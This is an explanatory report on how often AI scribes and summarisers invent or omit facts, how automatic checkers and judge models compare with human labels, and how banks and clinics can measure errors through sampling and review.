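The last two rows divide the counts by 450, which gives them a common denominator that the two percentages lack. The doctors found nine omissions for every hallucination, even though the omission rate (3.45%) is only a little over twice the hallucination rate (1.47%). The 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so the model omitted a larger share of the clinically relevant sentences.

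Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A doctor who checks only what is in the note will miss the major omissions. To find them, she would have to go through an average of 110 transcript sentences per note, compared with 29 sentences in the note itself.

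The study's rates are probably lower than a clinic would see from the same model, because GPT-4 received finished transcripts and the study didn't count speech recognition errors. GPT-4 is also an old model now. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and they started from prompts used in the company's own product, but they report bad results as well as good ones. In one experiment, the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note and produced 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 in an earlier experiment without that step.

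### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but doctors sign whole notes. If each sentence has probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

With *p* = 1.47% and *n* = 30, close to the average length in the study, this is 1 − 0.9853^30, or about 36%. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about seven such drafts. For major hallucinations alone, *p* is 0.65% and the chance is about 18%, or three or four drafts a day.

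Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a noisy room or a badly designed template can cause several in the same note. When errors cluster, fewer notes contain them. A 30-sentence note has 0.44 hallucinated sentences on average. If these always came in groups of four, only 11% of notes would contain any. If no note had more than one, 44% would, which is the maximum at this rate, so the 36% calculated for independent errors is close to the worst case.

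The experiment that listed facts first is a cluster of this kind, with 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 of the 450 notes. If its notes were of ordinary length, excluding it lowers *p* to about 1.1% and the chance of at least one hallucination in a 30-sentence note to about 29%. Fox and colleagues' data also suggest some clustering. They estimate that their three scribes made about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. Scattered at random, those errors would have appeared in about 37% of the notes, but they appeared in 31%. The estimate of 265 depends on which findings count as repeats of the same error, and their other method gives at least 352, which would mean stronger clustering.

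Inventions tend to cluster in the same notes, so a doctor who finds one in a draft has reason to read the rest more closely. Clustering also makes small spot checks less reliable, because a clinic that pulls ten notes at random is more likely to miss the bad ones.

### One wrong dose

Suppose one scribe makes ten errors in 1,000 sentences, all of them harmless adjectives, such as "pleasant" for "cheerful". Another makes one error in 1,000 sentences, writing 50 mg of a drug where the doctor said 5 mg. A buyer who compares only their error rates, 1% and 0.1%, will choose the second scribe, even though its error could poison a patient.

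Asgari and colleagues go beyond sorting errors into major and minor by adapting a method that regulators use for medical devices. They estimate how likely a type of error is and how much harm it could do, then combine the two into a level of risk. The scale of harm runs from "minor", such as a passing injury to one patient, through "significant", "considerable" and "major", which includes the death of one patient, to "catastrophic", the death of several. A rare error that could cause severe harm can therefore rank above a common one that only annoys people.

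The grading changed how they judged their prompts. They counted one revised prompt among their best because it produced fewer major omissions than the original, even though it produced slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

The method is weaker at estimating likelihood. It rates an error's likelihood "very low" if it occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, but each experiment had only 25 notes. In the best-known result, a set of prompts produced no major omissions in 25 notes. Even if those notes were a fair sample, the true rate could be as high as 11% of notes. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean notes, as it did for the loan summaries. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to compare them, so new consultations would probably give worse results.

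Graders also have to agree on what is serious. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two AI models graded the importance of the same clinical details without written instructions. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written guide to the grades, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. Two clinicians who used the guide on separate samples matched its grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. A hospital that wants to compare scribes by severity should therefore write down what each grade means before grading starts.

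### Tests of products on sale

Ontario offers a striking example of a buyer that tested for accuracy and then gave the results little weight. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, sent two simulated recordings to companies bidding to sell scribes to the province's doctors, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the 20 companies that won approval:

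- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- 9 invented content, including referrals for therapy, blood tests and a statement that there were "no masses found".
- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests.

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 159. There was no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on it and still win approval. The companies also generated their notes offline, so they could run a recording several times and submit the best result, although they had to attest that the notes were unedited.

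Two recordings are too few to establish an error rate. Every company got the same two, so the 12 wrong drugs may all come from one name that is hard to make out. But the companies knew the recordings would decide a contract, and most of them still got a prescription wrong. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tests were at least a year old when the audit appeared in May 2026.

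The minister responsible replied that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions (CP24, 2026). This relies entirely on doctors reviewing the notes, but Ontario did not require them to confirm in the software that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into making that confirmation mandatory and to set minimum scores in future tenders, but it rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight.

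The Auditor General pointed to England as a better example, because guidance from April 2025 told its health service to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Sixteen months after that guidance, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device.

Fox and colleagues partly answer Falk, since they collected their notes between June and August 2026. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would often supply names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure is 24.8%.

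Those percentages depend heavily on the standard of proof. Fox and colleagues had one AI model propose errors, then had the same model and a second one from another company try to refute the more important ones. When they told a reviewing model to reject anything it could defensibly reject, 9.3% of a sample of these proposed errors survived. With a lenient instruction and nothing else changed, 79.0% survived. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. Their headline figure uses a strict standard, and clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. A physician on the team also judged nine rejected candidates to be genuine errors, so the strict count is probably too low. The work is a preprint, and its lead author is at Composo, a company that evaluates AI output.

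Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries. Differences in standards may explain much of this spread. The checklist also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

### Time saved, and notes written by hand

Doctors want AI scribes because typing notes takes up much of their day. A *Journal of the American Medical Association* study of five hospitals, described by HealthDay, found that a year after installation the heaviest users saved more than half an hour of work a day. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports a gain of only about half an extra patient visit a week and no significant drop in after-hours work on records. A trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking. Cheng's (2026) *Artificial intelligence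 (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* reports that the trial found some improvement in burnout but also clinically significant inaccuracies.

If a scribe saves a doctor half an hour over a day of 20 visits, it saves her a minute and a half per visit. Replaying a ten-minute consultation to check the note would take several times longer than that. In practice she has time only to read the draft and compare it with what she remembers, so the scribe is worth using only if that check is enough.

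Clinician-written notes are the proper comparison for AI notes, and they contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own test, clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than GPT-4's but slightly more hallucinations. Fox and colleagues' companion paper used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some differences are facts a sensible doctor would leave out. Others are real errors, such as recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. Researchers often use such notes as the *reference answer*, which they treat as correct when scoring a machine, so an AI scribe can lose marks where its note is right and the clinician's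 is wrong.

In other comparisons, people did better. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its product's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The largest comparison of products, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Eleven scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who or what wrote them. Two visits had accented speech, one had background noise and one had masked speakers, according to NEJM Clinician. People scored higher on all five visits, and HealthDay (2026) reports the widest gap as 43.8 to 20.3 out of 50. The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes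 compared to human clinicians* (2026).

These scores measure the quality of a note, not the harm it could do, and raters using this kind of scale do not always agree. In one older study that Fox and colleagues cite, two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency notes had a correlation of only 0.07. The people in Reddy's study also worked from recordings, presumably without patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than those doctors write on a busy day. Still, the gap is wide enough that a clinic shouldn't assume a scribe's draft is as good as a careful doctor's note.

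Reddy, Asgari and Fox all scored drafts, but the note that affects patients is the one a clinician has corrected and signed. Abridge, which makes the scribe that Boyer uses, told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. This will reveal a wrong dose that the doctor noticed and changed, but if the draft omits something the doctor has also forgotten, there will be no edit to detect.

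## Automatic checkers measured against human readers

An AI scribe saves a doctor about a minute and a half per visit, which is too little time to compare the note with a transcript. A program can do this in seconds. A *checker* is a program, often itself a language model, that tests whether a source supports a claim. A *judge model* is a language model that grades whole outputs or chooses between two of them. Both make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often its judgments match those of people who have read the source.

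### A checker at work

Suppose the bank in the loan example uses a language model to summarise the reports that borrowers send it every quarter, and a checker to test the summaries. The manufacturer's latest report contains these six statements, the last of them in a note nine pages after the others:

- On 30 June debt was $64 million, down from $68 million on 31 March.
- Preliminary figures put yearly earnings at $20 million.
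- The company closed its Dayton warehouse in April.
- Sales to German customers rose 12% over the quarter.
- The bank has not agreed to lift the bar on dividends.
- Debt figures in this report leave out equipment leases of $5 million.

The model produces this summary: "Debt fell to $64 million because the company closed its Dayton warehouse. Yearly earnings are $20 million. Including leases, the company owes $69 million. The bank has lifted the bar on dividends and will review the loan in September."

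Designs vary, but a typical checker splits the summary into claims and searches the source for the passages closest to each one. It then decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or are silent on it, and combines the verdicts into a result for the whole summary. A simple checker might give these results:

| Claim | Correct verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Debt fell to $64 million | Supported | Supported |
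| The company closed its Dayton warehouse | Supported | Supported |
| Yearly earnings are $20 million | Not supported as stated | Supported |
| The company owes $69 million including leases | Supported | Silent |
| The bank has lifted the bar on dividends | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The bank will review the loan in September | Silent | Silent |

The summary has four errors. The checker finds two of them, the dividend bar and the September review. It also flags the correct figure of $69 million as an error.

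The checker misses one of the errors because it splits the first sentence. The word "because" in that sentence is invented, since nothing in the report connects the warehouse with the fall in debt. But the checker tests the two halves separately, without the "because", and both are true. Splitting less finely would keep the link, but a single verdict would then cover several statements.

The search causes the false alarm. To confirm the $69 million, the checker has to add the $5 million in the note to the $64 million nine pages earlier, and a search that returns only the closest passage will not find both. Giving the checker the whole report avoids the search, but there is little evidence on how well checkers work on long documents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes a severe shortage of test sets with long sources, partly because long sources make labeling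 hard for people.

The check of the earnings claim fails at the verdict. The claim matches the source almost word for word but omits "preliminary". That word matters to the bank because the company is over its debt limit with earnings of $20 million, but if the final figure is $22 million, the limit rises to $66 million and the company is within it.

Combining the verdicts can also mislead. Many tests fail a summary if any claim in it fails, which gives the right result here even though one of the three flags is wrong. Reporting the share of supported claims is less strict, but it counts a wrong review date as heavily as a wrong permission to pay dividends. Because every step starts from the summary, the checker also cannot detect that the summary leaves out the German sales.

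### Ten kinds of error

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, sorts the errors in summaries of financial text into ten types. The examples here are invented and refer to the manufacturer's report.

| Error type | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Attributes a fact to the wrong party | The bank closed its Dayton warehouse. |
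| Numerical error | Gets a number, percentage or date wrong | Debt was $46 million on 30 June. |
| Negation flip | Reverses or drops a "not" | The bank has agreed to lift the bar on dividends. |
| Temporal confusion | Puts events at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Debt was $64 million on 31 March. |
| Causal fabrication | Invents a cause | Debt fell because the company closed its warehouse. |
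| Unsupported inference | Draws a conclusion that goes beyond the text | The company's finances are sound. |
| Detail fabrication | Invents a specific detail | The bank will review the loan in September. |
| Merging claims | Fuses separate statements into a false one | Sales from the Dayton warehouse to German customers rose 12%. |
| Omission of qualifiers | Turns a tentative statement into a definite one | Yearly earnings are $20 million. |
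| Over-generalisation | Widens a narrow claim | Sales rose 12% over the quarter. |

Most of the examples use almost only words from the report, so a checker that relies on similar wording will pass many of them. An omitted qualifier counts as a hallucination in this scheme because it makes the remaining statement false, but leaving out the German sales altogether would not count.

The ten types show which errors can occur, but not how often. Pawar and colleagues had a language model write fictional financial texts of about 500 words, most designed to provoke one type of error in a summary. GPT-4.1 then labelled the summaries, and human readers might have labelled them differently.

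The detectors in the study work without the source, for cases where no trusted document exists. *Semantic entropy*, an established method, compares a model's answers to the same question, repeated several times, and measures how much they differ in meaning. It was nearly useless on the financial summaries. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, it grouped all the answers as having the same meaning, because swapping one name or figure barely changes the overall meaning of a paragraph and the model often makes the swap with confidence. On summaries by GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best of the 13 methods tested scored 0.75. A bank that has the borrower's report should therefore check summaries against it rather than treat ten matching summaries as confirmation.

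### Sixty-five flags, sixteen errors

Suppose the bank's summaries contain 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. The checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, or about one in four. The checker is wrong about a small share of the true claims, but there are 49 times as many true claims as false ones. In general,

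*share of flags that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

where *p* is the share of claims that are false, *c* is the share of false claims the checker catches and *f* is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would raise 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, and four in five would be right. If only two were false, about 3% of the flags would be right. So when the bank switches to a more accurate summarising model, its checker's flags become less believable, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking properly.

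The checker can still be worth using. At two minutes a claim, a reviewer needs a little over two hours to examine the 65 flagged claims, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewer judges every flag correctly, the share of false claims falls from 2% to 0.4%. Whether the four remaining errors are acceptable depends on how much harm they could do.

The bank should send its reviewer the flagged claims rather than the full summaries that contain them. If each summary has 20 claims and the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, a summary without errors has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.95^20). Staff who reread every flagged summary in full would therefore reread most of the error-free ones.

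### The summaries that checkers disagreed on

The 80% and 5% are invented. To measure a real checker's rates, researchers need summaries that people have already labelled. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a set, *FaithBench*, from summaries by ten models then in common use, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran five checkers over a larger collection and kept the passages whose summaries the checkers disagreed on most, because checkers already catch obvious hallucinations and human labelling is expensive. The final set had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

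The best of the 12 checkers tested reached a *balanced accuracy* of 58%. This measure averages the share of hallucinated summaries a checker catches and the share of clean ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, used as a judge, scored 45%.

These results give little evidence of how well checkers handle ordinary summaries, because the test set consists mostly of summaries on which checkers disagreed about whether there was a hallucination. At least one checker must be wrong about each of those, which lowers the scores. The selection does not fully explain the low scores, though. GPT-4-Turbo was not used to choose the summaries and still scored only 58%, which suggests that many of them were hard for checkers in general.

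The summaries were hard for people to judge too. Eleven readers, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled them, with at least two readers for each summary. When the readers worked independently, their agreement was in some cases as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Discussion raised agreement to 0.75 for choosing between "consistent" and "unwanted", the label for a clear and harmful hallucination. It was 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option.

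The readers could also label an addition "benign" if the passage did not support it but a reader would accept it, such as common knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations among the ten models, at 49%. Including questionable and benign ones raised its rate to 84% and dropped it to joint seventh. Neither ranking is more correct, because a bank may welcome an explanation of a technical term in a summary for new staff, but not in one it will use as evidence of what the borrower reported.

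In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), researchers tried to improve automatic judging by showing a judge model hallucinations that people had already marked in other models' summaries of the same article. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), this brought the judge much closer to the human labels. The method works well for a fixed set of articles that models summarise repeatedly, but a report that a bank has just received has no labelled summaries to use as examples.

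### Newer checkers and leaderboards

Checkers have improved since FaithBench. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, a small model that takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict with an explanation. They tested it on 12 sets of labelled claims using *macro-F1*, which averages a checker's scores for the two verdicts, faithful and hallucinated. Each score combines how often the checker is right when it gives that verdict with the share of such cases it finds. FaithLens scored 86.4 on average and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the sets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one, so neither is clearly more accurate. But checking 1,200 samples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

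The scores behind these averages varied by test set, from 72.7 to 93.5 for GPT-5.2 and from 79.0 to 92.4 for FaithLens. Si and colleagues also tried breaking each claim into smaller facts before checking it, which raised FaithLens's score only from 86.4 to 86.6 and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. Their test items were already single claims, so this does not show that a checker can skip the splitting when it receives a whole summary.

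The test sets had been cleaned because an earlier team found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. Even a perfect checker would have lost marks on the mislabelled examples. Cleaning makes comparisons between checkers fairer, but real documents also contain ambiguous passages, and a checker's score on a cleaned set is weak evidence of how it handles them.

Leaderboards use checkers to rank the models that write summaries. Vectara, which sells a checker called HHEM, gives each model the same unpublished articles to summarise. HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes a set of more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and dates the last update to May 2026. AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* reports hallucination rates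 on the enlarged set of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Those rates are the share of summaries that HHEM flagged, which may differ from the share that contain a hallucination. The bank's checker flags 6.5% of claims when only 2% are false. With the same letters as before, the correction is

*p = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)*

which gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If *f* were 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.5% would mean that 3.3% of claims are false. The gap between the two Gemini models is probably too wide to be checker error alone, but some of it could reflect length, since a longer summary contains more claims that could fail. The leaderboard also reports summary length and how often each model answers at all, and a buyer should read those columns too.

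FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched in December 2024, is closer to business use. It has 1,719 requests about documents in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The documents run up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. Judge models check whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support, and an answer also fails if it doesn't properly address the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the requests but changes the judges and their instructions.

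Gemini 2.5 Pro led their results with 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, down from GPT-5's 69.6%, so an upgrade can make a model less faithful on this test. The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17% by March 2026. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under the original judges. The preview may have differed from the released model, but the change of judges probably explains much of the nearly 14-point gap on the same requests.

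Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers, of which the document supported 252 and did not support 68. The counts in this table follow from their published percentages:

| Judge model | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new instructions | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 33 | 42 | 76% |
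| Gemini 2.5 Pro, old instructions | 23 | 19 | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| Passing every answer | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the judges tested but missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the answers were supported, so a judge that rarely flags an answer will usually be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best macro-F1, at 65.3, just ahead of GPT-5 at 65.2. But a bank that loses far more from a missed error than from a false alarm would choose GPT-5. Neither model comes near the 80% and 5% of the hypothetical checker, though the comparison is rough because these judges assessed whole answers, each with many claims.

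FACTS also tests for omissions, but only in answers to questions about images. People list the facts that each answer needs, and a judge model checks which of them the answer contains. The judge flagged 83% of the answers that human raters said left out too many of these facts, and the raters agreed with 65% of its flags. For the bank, most of the work would be writing such a list for each kind of report.

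### When the human label is wrong

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested that assumption on two standard sets of news summaries. QAGS-C has 235 summaries. Three people judged each sentence, and a summary counts as clean if a majority accepted every sentence. SummEval has 1,600 summaries and labels a summary hallucinated unless all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article.

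GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article and its summary, and had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported words they found, or write "none". Both models agreed with the human label on 83% of the summaries in QAGS-C and 85% in SummEval. The rest went to *adjudication*, which settles a disagreement or declares it unsettled. Two team members independently re-read all 41 disputed summaries from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

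| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed summaries re-read | 41 | 100 |
| Final verdict "hallucinated" | 34 (82.93%) | 73 (73%) |
| Disputes with both models against the label | 21 | 63 |
| Of those, decided for the models | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |
| Adjudicators agreed with each other | 36 (87.8%) | 83 (83%) |

The 82.93% and 73% are the shares of all disputes in which the adjudicators found a hallucination, including disputes where one model sided with the label against the other model. They don't measure how often the adjudicators preferred the models to the original readers. The fourth row gives that rate for cases where the models agreed with each other.

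The adjudicators sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported a hallucination in a summary that the original readers had passed, but in only 27 of the 40 where both found nothing wrong in a summary labelled hallucinated. A quoted phrase is easy to compare with the article, so the models may simply have pointed to real errors that the original readers overlooked. But the adjudicators also saw the models' explanations, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have influenced the decisions, an effect they could have measured by hiding the explanations from half the adjudicators.

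In 56 of the 100 SummEval cases, three experts had all given a summary full marks for consistency, but the adjudicators still found something in it that the article did not support. Reference labels are people's judgments under a particular rule, and another careful reading can change them and, with them, the checkers' scores. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, although neither model's verdicts had changed. A difference of a few points between two checkers may therefore come from the labels.

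The new labels are also open to question. The adjudicators were computer scientists who had not worked on hallucination before, and they used their own definitions of it. Their agreement with each other is weaker than it looks, because "hallucinated" was such a common verdict. Two people choosing that verdict at random, at the rate found in the final labels, would agree on about 72% of the QAGS-C cases and 61% of the SummEval cases. When the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by five votes, two of which came from the two models. This can have affected at most 5 of the 41 QAGS-C cases and 17 of the 100 SummEval cases.

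A larger gap is that nobody re-read the summaries on which both models agreed with the original readers' label, 194 of the 235 in QAGS-C. Any mistake the models share with those readers still counts as a correct verdict, so the new accuracy figures probably overstate the models' accuracy.

A bank that builds its own test set can avoid most of these problems. Two people should label each summary before they see the checker's output, using a separate label for unclear cases, since some texts can be read two ways. They should then re-read every case where the checker's label differs from theirs and a random sample of the cases where the labels match. If they re-read 100 of the matching cases and find no wrong labels, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the matching labels are wrong.

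## A summarising system in daily use at a regulated company

NatWest, a large British bank, uses a language model to summarise conversations between customers and their advisers. The system, AutoSumm, includes an automatic checker, and an adviser reviews each draft before it enters the customer's record. In *AUTOSUMM*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works and how often advisers change the drafts. They work for the bank and built the system they are assessing.

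### From the call to the customer's record

When the paper was written, AutoSumm was handling about 12,000 conversations a month for more than 300 advisers in one part of the bank, or about two per adviser per working day. Of these conversations, 82% lasted 15 minutes or less.

An off-the-shelf service transcribes the recording. Every 15 minutes AutoSumm collects the new transcripts, removes the names of customers and staff, and sends the text to a language model, initially OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its instructions are to work step by step, correct wrong speaker labels and cover six themes: what the adviser has to do next, the customer's personal circumstances, questions and answers, financial goals, current investments and attitude to risk. A call of up to 15 minutes produces a transcript of about 1,100 words and a summary of 100 to 150. AutoSumm then puts the names back, and the adviser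 should have the draft within an hour.

The bank saves the transcript with the summary, so a colleague who doubts a line six months later can check it against the transcript. A doctor using an AI scribe may not have a record to check.

In a pilot with ten advisers, short calls produced worse summaries with more hallucinations, so the team excluded calls under three minutes and transcripts under 50 words. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but a model with six themes to cover may well invent something when the customer only rang to move an appointment.

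The checker, DreamCatcher, first looks for names, dates, amounts of money and similar details in the summary that do not match the transcript. For each sentence with a mismatch, it finds the closest passages in the transcript and tests whether the sentence follows from them. If it tests only those sentences, as the description suggests, it can miss a false sentence whose details all match. For example, if a customer asks for a credit card limit of £10,000 and the adviser refuses, a summary saying the adviser agreed could pass because it contains no name or number that is missing from the transcript.

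DreamCatcher agreed with human labels on 75 of 76 test items, but only six or seven of those items contained a hallucination. A checker that misses a third of hallucinations would still catch six out of six about one time in eleven.

### What the figures measure

The best-known figure for AutoSumm is a "factual consistency rate" of 94%. Gupta and colleagues do not define it or say who measured it or on how many summaries. It may mean that 94% of summaries have no factual errors. If it means that 94% of individual statements are correct, the result is much worse, because a summary with ten statements would have a 46% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.94^10, if errors are independent).

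The team describes its other tests more clearly. Twenty-two advisers rated more than 150 summaries for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and gave 85% the top rating. The team also compared AutoSumm's output with 200 notes advisers had typed by hand, using ROUGE-1, a measure of how many individual words two texts share. The score was 0.44 out of 1. It is a weak measure of accuracy, because the typed notes were very inconsistent and changing "agreed" to "refused" alters only one word.

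The figures on editing come from more than 300 summaries over two weeks:

| What the adviser did | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 89% |
| Fixed grammar or added context | 8.5% |
| Changed a few words (fewer than five) | 1.5% |
| Rewrote sentences containing key information | 1% |

At 12,000 conversations a month, AutoSumm would write about 5,500 summaries in two weeks, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they chose these 300. Even if they chose at random, three major corrections in 300 summaries (1%) is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

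### What an unedited summary proves

An adviser may leave a draft unchanged because they checked it and it had no errors, because they missed an error, or because they saved it without reading it. The share of unedited summaries therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the model.

Suppose the last two rows of the table, 2.5% of summaries or 300 a month, are the ones in which an adviser corrected a factual error. The number of errors left in the records depends on what share of them the advisers catch:

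| Share of faulty drafts that advisers correct | Faulty drafts a month | Faulty summaries saved to records |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 0 |
| Half | 600 | 300 |
| A quarter | 1,200 | 900 |

The edit figures would be the same in all three rows. If the 94% refers to whole summaries and describes the same drafts, 720 summaries a month are faulty, and advisers correct about four in ten of them. That share is a rough estimate, because some small edits may have changed only the wording, and some of the "added context" may have corrected an omission.

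During the pilot, the team started tracking edits because advisers could not consistently give feedback on each summary. Advisers who had no time to rate a summary may not have had time to check it either.

People are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this bias with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage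 points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger.

The trial was small, and NatWest's advisers may well do better than the doctors did, because recognising a mistake about a conversation you took part in an hour ago is easier than diagnosing a patient from a written case. But half of the recommendations in the altered set were wrong, whereas an adviser may see dozens of good summaries in a row and stop expecting errors.

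Editing also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had nearly 2,800 people review AI suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring some participants to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. An adviser who notices a slip in a draft is in a similar position, because she has to type to fix it and faces no consequences that day if she leaves it.

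Gupta and colleagues report that AutoSumm saves an average of 15 minutes per call, or 3,000 hours a month at this volume, but they do not report how long advisers spend reviewing the summaries, which the bank could record. At a normal reading speed, a 150-word summary takes more than half a minute to read, so an adviser who saves it after five seconds has not read it. A long viewing time would be weaker evidence that she had read it, since the draft may have been open while she did something else.

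A more direct test is to put known errors into a few drafts, count how many the advisers correct, and remove the rest before they reach the records. If advisers correct 12 out of 30, they catch about 40% of such errors. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the model makes, because a wrong surname is much easier to spot than a promise that the adviser never made.

### Three hundred clean summaries

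A person can also compare summaries with their transcripts. The average transcript at NatWest is about 1,700 words long. If a careful comparison takes 15 minutes, about half of it spent reading the transcript, comparing all 12,000 would take 3,000 hours a month, which is as much time as AutoSumm saves. Comparing a random sample of 300 would take 75 hours.

The sample size comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all summaries contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries are all free of errors is

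*(1 − p)^n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean sample of 300 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a bank that gets such a sample can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 100 shows only that the rate is below about 3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes a clean sample of about 3,000.

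The rule of 3/*n* applies only if the reviewers find no errors at all. Each error they find raises the number of summaries needed to show a rate below 1%:

| Errors found | Summaries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The bank has to fix the sample size before it starts checking. If it plans to check 300, finds an error at number 280 and carries on to 475, it has given itself a second chance to pass, so its confidence is less than 95%.

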